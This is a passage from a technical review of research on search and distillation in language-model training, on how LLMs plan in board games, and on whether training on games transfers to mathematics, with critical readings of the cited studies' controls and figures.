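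AlphaZero's network learns only the visit shares from each search, not which lines the search tried or why it dropped them. The network has to reproduce the result of all that work in one forward pass, but it can then play the improved move without extra computation.

A model can also learn to write out the search itself, including dead ends. In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues trained a transformer called Searchformer on records of A-star, a standard path-finding algorithm, solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Searchformer wrote a record of its search, followed by the solution. They then had it write several records for each puzzle and trained it on the shorter ones that still led to an optimal solution. The resulting model needed fewer search steps than A-star.

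In Stream of Search, also from 2024, Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on a number puzzle much like the Game of 24. The model learned from written searches that included mistakes and backtracking, and it solved more puzzles than one trained only on clean solutions. Further training on correct outcomes let it solve some puzzles that the original search programs had failed on.

A model that imitates records of searches uses tokens to search every time it answers, but it can keep working on a problem it can't solve immediately. The records also contain the search's inefficiencies. In both studies, the final result corrected for these because it shows which searches worked, regardless of the method they followed.

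### Rewards for single steps

A process reward model grades each step of a written solution. It could give a language model what Go programs get from a value network, and Patel points out that it could reinforce a sound beginning even when the answer is wrong. DeepSeek's difficulties with such grades show why most training still relies on final answers. Jang adds that when a text is treated as many separately rewarded actions, the random variation in different tokens interacts and can raise the variance of the update. According to Millidge, people have tried value functions on language models, and plain policy gradients did better.

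In one system, search and step grades did improve each other. In rStar-Math (January 2025), Guan and colleagues at Microsoft had small language models write mathematical solutions as steps with accompanying Python code, and discarded steps whose code failed to run. MCTS explored the steps and scored each by how often it led to a correct final answer. Those scores were too noisy to use as exact grades, so the researchers trained the grader only to prefer high-scoring steps over low-scoring ones. They then trained the next version of the model on the best solutions and repeated the cycle. They reported results on competition mathematics at about the level of OpenAI's o1-preview.

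This is close to the loop that DeepSeek could not get to work, but the conditions were favourable. Every problem had a known answer, and the code caught some errors early. A much larger model also wrote the first round of solutions, so the small models didn't have to start with a success rate near zero.

### On-policy distillation

Another way to get a signal at every token is on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the student's own text. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* likens this to a coach grading every move of a beginner's own chess game. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing without a coach, and imitating a teacher's texts to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches.

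The mark for a token x is

log p_teacher(x) − log p_student(x)

given the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the mark is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. In one example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fall on the words that start it down the wrong path. The wrong final answer gets none, because it follows naturally from what came before.

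Scoring a model's output only by what a teacher model would write next is a form of credit assignment, but it doesn't penalise a mistake that the teacher would also make. A tree search might reveal the consequences of that mistake.

On-policy distillation can take very little computation. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that solved 55.0 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used distillation to go from 60 to 70 per cent. It estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than training the model further to imitate a teacher's texts, though it extrapolated the figure for that alternative. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher,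 just as AutoGo's hours don't include training KataGo.

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how much the teacher matters. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student either by reinforcement learning on final answers or by distillation from an 8-billion-parameter model. In the full version of distillation, the student first imitates the teacher's texts, and the teacher then scores texts the student writes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

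| Training of the student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Full distillation, teacher without reinforcement learning | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Full distillation, teacher with reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| Same teacher, marking only | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Same teacher, imitation only | 76.0 | 22.4 |

Training a student with a teacher's signal at every token worked worse than rewarding only the final result when the teacher had not learned from final results. Even a 14-billion-parameter teacher without that training brought the student to only 72.8 per cent on MATH-500. With a trained teacher, the signal at every token worked better. Sang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama models and in programming. They used the same set of labelled problems throughout but did not hold compute constant, so the table doesn't show which method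 takes less compute once the teacher's training is included.

Rewards for final answers became useful again once the student was competent. In a separate test, distillation on half the problems brought the student to 75.4 per cent, and reinforcement learning on the other half raised this to 78.5 per cent. More training on the first half gave only 75.7 per cent.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that distillation has an advantage on problems the student never solves, because it needs a competent teacher rather than a successful attempt by the student. The student must still be able to produce text in a usable form. A blog summary of later research, also called *On Policy Distillation* (2026), reports that the teacher's marks can be unreliable on long tasks.

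Marking more tokens doesn't always help. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student that reached 38.4 per cent accuracy with marks on a random 80 per cent of its tokens, compared with 30.2 per cent when all of them were marked. Dropping marks at random can't make the remaining ones more informative, so a shortage of information was not what limited this student's accuracy.

Training on selected tokens can also help. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) compares a small model's token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference to train a larger model. In seven of eight settings, training on only the tenth of positions where the small model's behaviour had changed most gave better results than training on every position. In the eighth, the results were equal.

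## How language models plan when they play board games

Researchers can also run small-compute game experiments on large language models themselves, without training anything. They give a trained model a board position as text, and it writes out its reasoning and names a move. The reasoning often looks like a tree search, with lines such as "if I play here, they must block there". Researchers don't yet know whether the model chooses its move because of those lines.

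A model's written reasoning can be sorted simply by keyword. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) counts "prevent" as a sign of blocking and "their strategy" as a sign of modelling the opponent. Keywords show which topics the text mentions, but not which moves the model compared or how far ahead it looked.

### From written reasoning to a search tree

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used reasoning traces to recover the moves that language models considered. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, where, unlike in Connect Four, players may use any empty cell. The researchers expected this game to be rarer in training data than chess or Go, and psychologists had already modelled how people play it. The tournament had 27 models and four games per pair. Thirteen of the models return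 only a summary of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, using 9,696 full reasoning traces from 1,092 games.

A judge model, GPT-5, read each trace and listed every move the playing model explicitly considered, arranged as a tree. The playing model's candidate moves form the first level, the opponent's replies form the second, and so on. Breadth is the number of candidates at the first level. Depth is the length of the longest line in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. If a trace contains one candidate move with two possible replies and a second candidate with none, its breadth is 2 and its depth is 2.

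The trees were shallow, with average depths ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the models and a mean of 1.78. A sample of 140 hand-transcribed traces contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no reply.

A 2023 study by van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and further as they gain expertise. The researchers inferred this depth by fitting a search model to the players' moves, since they couldn't observe the players' thoughts. Part of the gap between humans and language models may come from this difference in method. A language model may also compute some look-ahead in its internal activations that never appears in its text.

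Models with larger trees won more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. Its weights were the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning must account for the gain. When Chen and colleagues used tree depth and breadth together to predict win rates, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). But the analysis included few models, and depth and breadth tended to rise together, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

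### What "myopic" means

The main result comes from predicting each model's move from its tree. Chen and colleagues scored positions with a formula h(s) that adds points for a player's pieces near the centre and unblocked patterns of two, three or four pieces, and subtracts points for the opponent's. They fitted the weights separately for each language model, then compared several rules for turning these scores into a value V for each candidate move.

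The full-tree rule scores the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best continuation for their own side. The myopic rule scores only the position right after the candidate move and ignores everything deeper. A third rule mixes the two:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (value of the best continuation for the player to move)

This is the myopic rule when γ = 0 and the full-tree rule when γ = 1. Under every rule, the probability of choosing a move is proportional to exp(V).

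Suppose move A scores 3 at first but −2 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 1 at first and 0 after it. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 0.88, and the full-tree rule gives it 0.12. The mixed rule gives both moves equal probability at γ = 0.5.

One model produced too few usable trees to fit. The myopic rule predicted the moves of each of the other 13 models better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In the human study, by contrast, the search model predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did.

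A myopic player in this sense can still respond to immediate threats. If the opponent has three in a row with an open fourth cell, the board after each candidate move shows whether that threat remains, so the formula can favour a block without examining any reply. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more. The myopic rule does not account for longer sequences, such as a forced block that opens a second threat elsewhere.

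Chen and colleagues checked the fit in two ways. First, they generated artificial moves from each rule, using the models' real trees, and tested whether the fitting procedure could identify which rule had produced them. It did so for 12 of the 13 models, failing only for the one with the least data. Second, they replaced the scoring formula with a more general one that works without assuming which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fitted better for all 13 models, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them, and reached 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Some models may therefore give deeper positions more weight than the main result suggests.

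Neither check rules out a bias in how the trees are produced. If a model writes most about the move it already favours, that move collects the most replies. The full-tree rule scores a move by the reply that is worst for the model, so it lowers the favoured move's score, while candidates with no replies keep their initial scores. The rule could then predict badly even for a model that had used its look-ahead.

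### Whether the judge reads the trace correctly

On the 140 hand-transcribed traces, ten from each model, the judge's trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the human ones, where 1 means identical. Depth matched exactly in 98.6 per cent of traces, breadth in 87.9 per cent and the whole tree in 75.0 per cent. Half of the mismatched trees were off by at most one move.

The judge was less accurate at deeper levels of the tree, finding 97.3 per cent of the moves at the first level but 83.7 per cent at the fourth. It added about as many deep moves that weren't there as it missed, so it didn't make the trees look shallower. The errors put the full-tree rule at some disadvantage, because only that rule uses the deeper levels, but they seem too few to explain a ratio of more than two to one.

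### Whether the trace determines the move

A model could write an elaborate analysis but choose its move for other reasons. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning traces, gave each model its shortened trace and had it name a move without further reasoning. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, had labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it discussed. A human check of 150 paragraphs largely confirmed its labels.

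Deleting only the paragraphs that announce the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of turns. The table shows the share of turns in which the move changed when the analysis of one candidate was also deleted. Each cell lists the results for the three models in order.

| Deleted besides the final decision | Analysis of the chosen move | Longest analysis of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
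| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All but paragraphs on the candidate itself | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| All but paragraphs on the candidate or on replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The first row is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the move. Other things also influence it, since the models still chose the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of turns after all their analysis of that move was removed. The second row shows that the paragraphs about the candidate move are nearly enough to restore the original choice.

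Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that the last step from text to move relies on shallow paragraphs, but it doesn't rule out that deeper analysis helped produce those paragraphs. Their conclusion that deeper look-ahead has a negligible causal effect therefore goes a little too far. A paragraph saying that a certain move wins by force counts as shallow because it mentions only that move, but the model may have reached that verdict by working out a long line just before it. In that case, restoring the paragraph also restores the result of the deep search. A stricter test would delete a deep line and let the model rewrite everything that came after it.

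### Losing track of the board

Ignoring deep lines may also be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a model's representation of the board becomes unreliable after a few imagined moves, acting on it could lead to worse play than ignoring it.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) measured how well language models keep track of a game, whether or not they play it well. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal logical language and must work out everything else from them. The study gave four language models the rules of 35 games and compared their answers with an exact simulator's. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right in every detail.

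| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one given move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| Complete list of legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Position after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Five legal moves of its own, and the resulting position | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

None of these tasks requires choosing a good move, so the errors can't be failures of search. They accumulate roughly as independent errors would. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 0.956 probability of getting each step right, it would get five in a row right 80 per cent of the time, somewhat more than the measured 73.4 per cent. In chess, it computed the next position correctly in 85 per cent of cases but listed all the legal moves correctly in only 15 per cent. A player needs only one legal move, so omitting some matters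 only if a good one is among them.

To test whether the models were applying the rules or recognising familiar games, Świechowski and colleagues replaced names in the rules, such as "cell" and "capture", with random strings or unrelated dictionary words. On the five-move task, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 73.4 per cent to 64.3 with random strings and to 52.3 with dictionary words, whose ordinary meanings seemed to interfere. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 38.9 per cent to 7.9 with random strings and 1.4 with dictionary words. The researchers call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS-120B.

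Some mistakes came from applying common sense instead of the rules. One game's description lacked two rules that a human reader would expect, and the models applied them anyway. In another game, which allowed only horizontal and vertical steps, the models sometimes proposed diagonal ones. A few failures were formatting errors, such as when Gemini 2.5 Pro had the right facts but put the brackets in the wrong places.

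Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. If the model loses track of most games within five moves, its deep lines would be unreliable, which could explain its myopia in four-in-a-row. But pieces in that game never move or leave the board, so positions are much easier to track than in most of the 35 games, which weakens this explanation. Neither study measured both tracking and search in the same game.

### Chess between current models

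All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and public contests show how much stronger newer ones have become. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess exhibition between eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom reported that the models received the position as text, had no tools, and got no check on whether a move was legal before playing it. The permanent ranking comes from a separate tournament in which every pair of models plays over a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

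Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking in February 2026, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation. The same update added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, but not Go.

The independent website ChessBenchLLM has more recent chess ratings. Its *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates how language models would rank among human players on Lichess, based on the models' games against one another and against programs of known strength. The figures below are from 15 November 2026.

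| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2,178 | 1,973–2,384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, no reasoning | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | 118 | 99.6% |
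| GPT-5.4, high | 1,148 | 956–1,339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 681 | 539–823 | 52 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 345 | 223–468 | 48 | 92.8% |

The best current models play like strong club players. Their ranking is uncertain because they have played few games and their rating intervals overlap. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the few models from the four-in-a-row analysis with a reasonable number of games here, is rated more than 1,500 points below the leader. It is unknown whether the leaders are also myopic.

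The last column helps to distinguish a model's ability to read the board from its ability to choose good moves. A model whose attempted moves are legal 92.8 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal attempt. At 99.7 per cent, the chance is 89 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reach 99.7 per cent, but their ratings are about 1,000 points apart. Failure to read the current position can't explain that gap, though the weaker model might still lose track of the board when looking ahead.

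A model can achieve a high rating without writing out a plan. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, writes no reasoning before it moves, but it outranks many later reasoning models, presumably because its training data included a great many game records. The benefit of reasoning varies a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash rises from 328 points at minimal effort to 1,866 at medium effort, while GPT-5.5 scores 523, 464, 378 and 501 as effort increases across its four levels.

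Rankings like this go out of date whenever a new model is released, and replaying every pair takes a lot of compute. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describes a system for ten games that gives more matches to pairs whose order is still uncertain. It needed about 62 per cent fewer matches than a full schedule.

### Hidden reasoning

Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that the Gemini models' internal "thoughts" reveal strategic reasoning about piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The four-in-a-row experiments suggest that a trace can contain analysis that has little effect on the move, so this claim should be treated with caution. Outside researchers can't check it using Chen and colleagues' method, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally provide only summaries of their models' reasoning.

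A summary of a model's reasoning cannot replace the full trace. If the summary omits a line of play that the model examined, the extracted tree will be too small by an unknown amount. The deletion test does not work on a summary at all, because the model chose its move after reading the full trace. Deleting a paragraph from the summary therefore cannot show how the corresponding reasoning affected the move.

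Researchers can compare a closed model's judgements with those of programs whose methods they know. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked models to predict the outcomes of 121 board games, most of them newly invented. GPT-5's predictions were close to those of a program that played the games out with Monte Carlo tree search, which suggests that GPT-5 might have simulated play too. But open models such as DeepSeek R1 simulated play in only a minority of their reasoning traces, and more often reasoned by analogy or tried to calculate the outcome mathematically.

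The human study offers a better method because it estimated planning depth from moves alone. Researchers could fit the same search model to the moves of the 13 closed systems in the four-in-a-row tournament. Fitting it to the open models' moves as well would put language models and people on the same scale, and show whether the depth inferred from a model's moves matches the depth of the lines of play it writes out.

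## Training language models on games and testing them on other tasks

The models in those contests learned board games as a by-product of general training. Some researchers instead deliberately train a language model on games, then test it on mathematics or science. If its scores rise, it may have learned something general about reasoning from the games, or it may only have learned to put its answers where the grader looks for them. These studies need good controls to distinguish between the two explanations.

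### Turning search records into text

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained language models on explanations built from records of Monte Carlo tree search. They first trained a small search program for each of four games: Connect Four, a simplified Othello, Domineering (players place dominoes until one of them can't) and Tic-Tac-Chess (noughts and crosses with pieces that move like queens). The programs use EfficientZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game. The paper calls the programs' output superhuman, but bases this on what AlphaZero and its successors achieved with far larger networks.

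At each position the program runs 50 simulations and records its chosen move, visit counts and values for up to eight moves, and the continuations it examined. Software then replays each record in the real game, discards it if the rules contradict it, and turns the rest into short explanations. Each explanation covers the chosen move, at most one alternative (the most visited) and at most one reply by the opponent. It compares the two moves only if the chosen one leads to a better final result or has a value at least 0.05 higher. It leaves out the visit counts and values. The explanations therefore give the language model very little of the search tree, and no line longer than two plies.

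A fifth of the 15,600 examples ask about the board instead, such as what occupies a square or which moves are legal.

Molfetta and colleagues compared two ways of training on this material. In plain imitation, the model learns to write the explanations. In their main method, the model writes its own answer, and a frozen copy of the model that has also read the explanation supplies a target probability for every token. This is on-policy distillation, with the copy that has read the explanation serving as the teacher instead of a stronger model. Each run took 1,000 steps on one graphics card.

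The control experiment used the main method but took the moves and their brief justifications from a simple rule-based program that doesn't search. Each table cell gives the average score on six mathematics tests, then the percentage of games won on 15 board games not used in training.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Rule-based control | Search distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 / 15 | 30.3 / 20 | 33.9 / 35 | 36.6 / 45 |
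| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 / 45 | 46.8 / 55 | 51.0 / 45 | 51.4 / 55 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 / 54 | 75.4 / 16 | 74.9 / 56 | 75.0 / 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 / 45 | 20.2 / 45 | 19.3 / 50 | 19.2 / 50 |

### How much the search contributed

Search distillation raised the smallest model's mathematics average by 12.5 points. The control raised it by 9.8 without any search, so the search records account for the other 2.7. In the other three rows, search distillation and the control differ by less than half a point.

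Even the 2.7 is uncertain, because it comes from a single training run of each kind. When Molfetta and colleagues scored the same configuration under a different evaluation set-up, its average was 31.9 instead of 36.6. The evidence from the games is also limited. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5 per cent, as they would be with 20 games per model. If each model did play 20 games, the gap between 35 and 45 per cent is two wins.

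The control may have gained so much because the frozen copy ran with its thinking mode on while the student's was off. Training the student to match that copy could pass on a habit of careful reasoning that the model already had, whatever the game. Consistent with this, the Llama model, which has no thinking mode, gained nothing in mathematics from either version. Molfetta and colleagues did not test this explanation, but training on explained answers to questions unrelated to games would help to settle it.

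Varying the rules may matter as much as search. When the training set included nine variants of each game, such as Connect Four with locked columns, the smallest model's average rose another 2.6 points to 39.2.

The paper also plots existing models' scores on its board games against their average scores on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of expert knowledge. Models that do well on the games tend to do well on the tests. The caption calls this a link with mathematical accuracy, although neither test is mainly about mathematics. Larger models are better at most things, so the correlation is not evidence that training on games improves performance on other tasks.

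### Self-play on three simple games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by having it play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move but used no search, and its only reward was the result of the game. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took about 25 hours on eight H100 graphics cards, or 200 GPU-hours.

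Because one player's win is the other's loss, and moving first can be an advantage, they kept a separate baseline b for each role in each game. After a game with result R (1, 0 or −1), the baseline becomes

0.95 · b + 0.05 · R

and the player's moves are reinforced in proportion to R − b. Without these separate baselines, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

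The table shows averages over eight tests: the same six mathematics tests, GPQA-Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The imitation column shows results for models trained on 25,000 games that a larger Qwen model won.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
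| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Three training runs of the smallest model, each with a different random seed, scored within about half a point of each other, so chance doesn't explain the gain. Imitation training still scored below self-play when it was given twice as many games.

The choice of opponent made a large difference. Trained on Kuhn poker alone, the same model averaged 43.4 after self-play, but only 33.4 after playing against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 after playing against Mistral Small 3, both below its untrained score. These lower scores are the study's best evidence that practice at answering in the right form can't explain all of the improvement from self-play, because the models trained against fixed opponents got that practice too. But the comparison favours self-play, because the model was still losing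 every game to Gemini at step 16 and so had little to learn from, whereas in self-play it won about half its games from the start.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits of reasoning from the games and applied them to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to label the model's reasoning. By the end of training, GPT-4.1 identified case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of poker games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78 and 28 per cent respectively. The close match for case-by-case analysis is weak evidence of transfer, since many mathematics problems require separate cases anyway.

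They also compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems, which brought the smallest model to 46.0. Training on three simple games had therefore worked nearly as well as training on mathematics. Training on both gave 46.5 when the games came first and about 48 when they came second. If the model had learned separate skills from the games and the problems, the combined gain should have been larger, although later improvements may be harder to achieve. The overlap suggests that much of each gain came from bringing out abilities the model already had.

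### Answer format

The MMLU-Pro results support the same conclusion. Self-play raised Octothinker's MMLU-Pro score from 30.8 to 49.3 per cent. The model can't have learned any law or biology from tic-tac-toe, so it must have become better at using or presenting what it knew.

A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may ramble or never state its answer in the required form. An automatic grader will count such replies as wrong. In SPIRAL, the Qwen base model, before training on games, won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that chose legal moves at random won 24.5 per cent. Since the model did worse than random, it probably lost many games through invalid replies.

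The jump was even larger in Pig Dice, a game of rolling for points that wasn't used in training. The base model won 0.2 per cent of its games against Gemini. After training on just one of tic-tac-toe, poker or negotiation, it won over 97 per cent, and so did the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which had no training on these games. Luck matters too much in Pig Dice for skill to produce such a score against a competent opponent, so these figures mostly seem to show which models can take part in the game properly.

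The two studies also report different scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base. On the same six mathematics tests, it averages 24.1 in Molfetta and colleagues' paper and 32.4 in SPIRAL. The difference is two thirds of the improvement that Molfetta and colleagues report. On MATH-500 alone, their best model scores 74.0, while the untrained model scores 73.4 in SPIRAL. The two papers' averages for the instruction-tuned Llama model, however, are within a point of each other. One would expect this pattern if the base model's score depended heavily on the prompt and on how strictly the grader checked the answer's format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes the same sensitivity in Qwen's mathematics models.

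Instruction-tuned models are therefore a fairer test, and their gains are much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points from self-play, although its average of 23.9 left plenty of room for improvement. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained between 1 and 2 points. The exact gain is unclear because the paper gives the model's final average as 75.5 in the text and 75.9 in a table, while the individual scores average 75.3.

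Molfetta and colleagues' rule-based control accounts for answer format well, because its training examples require the same kind of boxed answer. SPIRAL's imitation and fixed-opponent runs partly account for format.

### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Most of the large gains so far come from Qwen models, and a 2025 result is a reason to be cautious about those gains. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

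Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have been able to give better answers. Researchers disagree about how the training makes those answers more common. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability and can favour behaviours the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, one such behaviour is reasoning in the style of computer code.

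Another explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards makes the Qwen model retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the contamination explanation by training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised. Accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones.

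Memorised answers may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studied random rewards with OLMo-2 and found that the results depended on the starting model's abilities and on the prompt. Even when the problem was a string of random tokens, training had very different effects depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Apparently, a prompt can evoke useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce.

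Neither game study tested rewards assigned at random, regardless of the game's result. The closest test is Liu and colleagues' run against an opponent that played at random. They describe its rewards as randomised and similar to spurious ones, and report that training collapsed instead of improving the model. But the reward still depended on how well the model played, so the run doesn't show what a truly random reward would do.

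The mathematics problems weren't freshly generated either. The control models took the same tests, so contamination alone can't explain why self-play beat imitation, unless self-play is better at bringing out memorised answers. On AIME 2025, the newest of the six mathematics tests, self-play raised the smallest model's score from 6.2 to 13.3 per cent, a gain of about two problems in thirty.

### Why two models learned Countdown differently

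Experiments with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, suggest another reason why Qwen models gain more. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, using the public training code from TinyZero, a small project by Jiayi Pan and others. Both models started at a similarly low level. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent.

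The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' output: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors that appear in successful attempts, so it has little chance to reinforce backtracking in a model that almost never does it.

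To test this, they trained Llama briefly on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as Qwen, Llama matched or exceeded it. Llama did equally well when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left its accuracy at 30 to 35 per cent. These controls rule out the answer format and the extra length as explanations, which makes this the most carefully controlled of the game experiments here.

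Llama could also learn the habits from ordinary mathematical writing. Gandhi and colleagues selected web documents that contained them and had a larger Qwen model rewrite these as 8.3 million tokens of worked problems. After further pretraining on this text, Llama again learned Countdown about as well as Qwen. A matching set of documents without the habits, rewritten by the same model, helped little, so the benefit can't come simply from training on Qwen's prose.

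In this last experiment, something learned from mathematics helped with the game Countdown, whereas SPIRAL claims that games help with mathematics. The study didn't test whether practice at Countdown improves mathematics, but its result suggests a check for studies that do. If a game makes a model better at mathematics by encouraging it to backtrack and verify, the gain should be smaller in a model that already does both.

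### Where chess training stalled

Chess is a harder case because the model may lack knowledge of the game as well as reasoning habits. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each run took about 14 hours on four A100 graphics cards. The prompt listed the legal moves, and the models learned nothing useful without that list.

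The study compared two rewards. One gave a point only for the move in the puzzle's solution. The other gave every move a score equal to its chance of winning, as estimated by Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer. The graded reward generally worked better, and with the all-or-nothing reward two of the three models failed completely. But the best models levelled off at solving 25 to 30 per cent of the puzzles. A chess network rated about 1,800 solves 66.5 per cent, and the transformer supplying the rewards solves nearly all.

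The team trained two of the models on 1,000 explanations from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models' analyses became more thorough, but Qwen's accuracy levelled off at about the same point as without this training, and Llama's got worse. The explanations included only summaries of o3's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on its full reasoning would have helped.

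Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models have too little chess knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on. Before training, they asked each model for the position after one to five given moves, and every model scored zero. On choosing the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions scored 52 to 54 per cent, which is about chance. The base version of Llama scored only 12.7 per cent. A lack of chess knowledge alone would leave the score near 50 per cent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Answer format could therefore have distorted the base models' results here too, but the instruction-tuned versions also scored zero on tracking the board.

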